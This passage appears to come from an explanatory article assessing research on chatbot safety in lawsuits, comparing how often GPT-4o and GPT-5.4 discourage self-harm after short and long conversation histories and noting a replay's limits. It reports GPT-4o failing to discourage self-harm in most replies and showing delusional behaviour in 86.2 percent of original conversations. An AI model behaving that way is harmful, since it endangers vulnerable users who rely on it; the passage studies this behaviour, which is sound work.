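- Excerpts near the start of a conversation had fewer than 350 earlier messages, so the researchers had to leave them out of the longer test. The remaining excerpts may have been harder. For delusions and violence, the researchers also ran the comparison on a constant set of excerpts, which avoids this problem.
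- The score covers every user message in an excerpt, and some of those messages may not have called for discouragement.
- The judge saw the conversation history, so it wasn't blind to length.

The extra messages also added content, much of it written by GPT-4o. A future test could separate the effect of length from that of content by adding an equally long history on neutral subjects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 30 and 41 percent, it would need about 290 independent replies in each condition. Hundreds of replies to one person's message would not be enough, because they would show only how the model treats that message.

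The model mattered more than conversation length in this test. With short histories, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0 percent of replies and GPT-4o in 30.0 percent. Even with 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged it about twice as often as GPT-4o without them. This fits the plaintiffs' claim that GPT-4o was unusually unsafe. It also gives some support to the rival explanation that product changes caused the declines in their logs.

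Moore and colleagues did not test ChatGPT as the plaintiffs used it. They ran a November 2024 version of GPT-4o without ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions. It showed delusional behaviour in 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent in the original conversations. The missing features may explain part of that gap. Another part is probably due to the researchers choosing excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. A convincing replay for the lawsuits would need the exact versions from spring and summer 2025, which the plaintiffs could ask OpenAI to preserve.

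Even a real length effect of this size might not show that length caused the failure in one person's case. If 41.1 percent of replies fail after a long history and 30.0 percent would have failed without it, the extra messages account for about 27 percent of the late failures (11.1 ÷ 41.1), assuming they never turn a bad reply into a good one. Any single late failure would then probably have happened without them. Length would be the more likely explanation only if the failure rate more than doubled, or if a replay of that person's own conversation showed a much larger effect.
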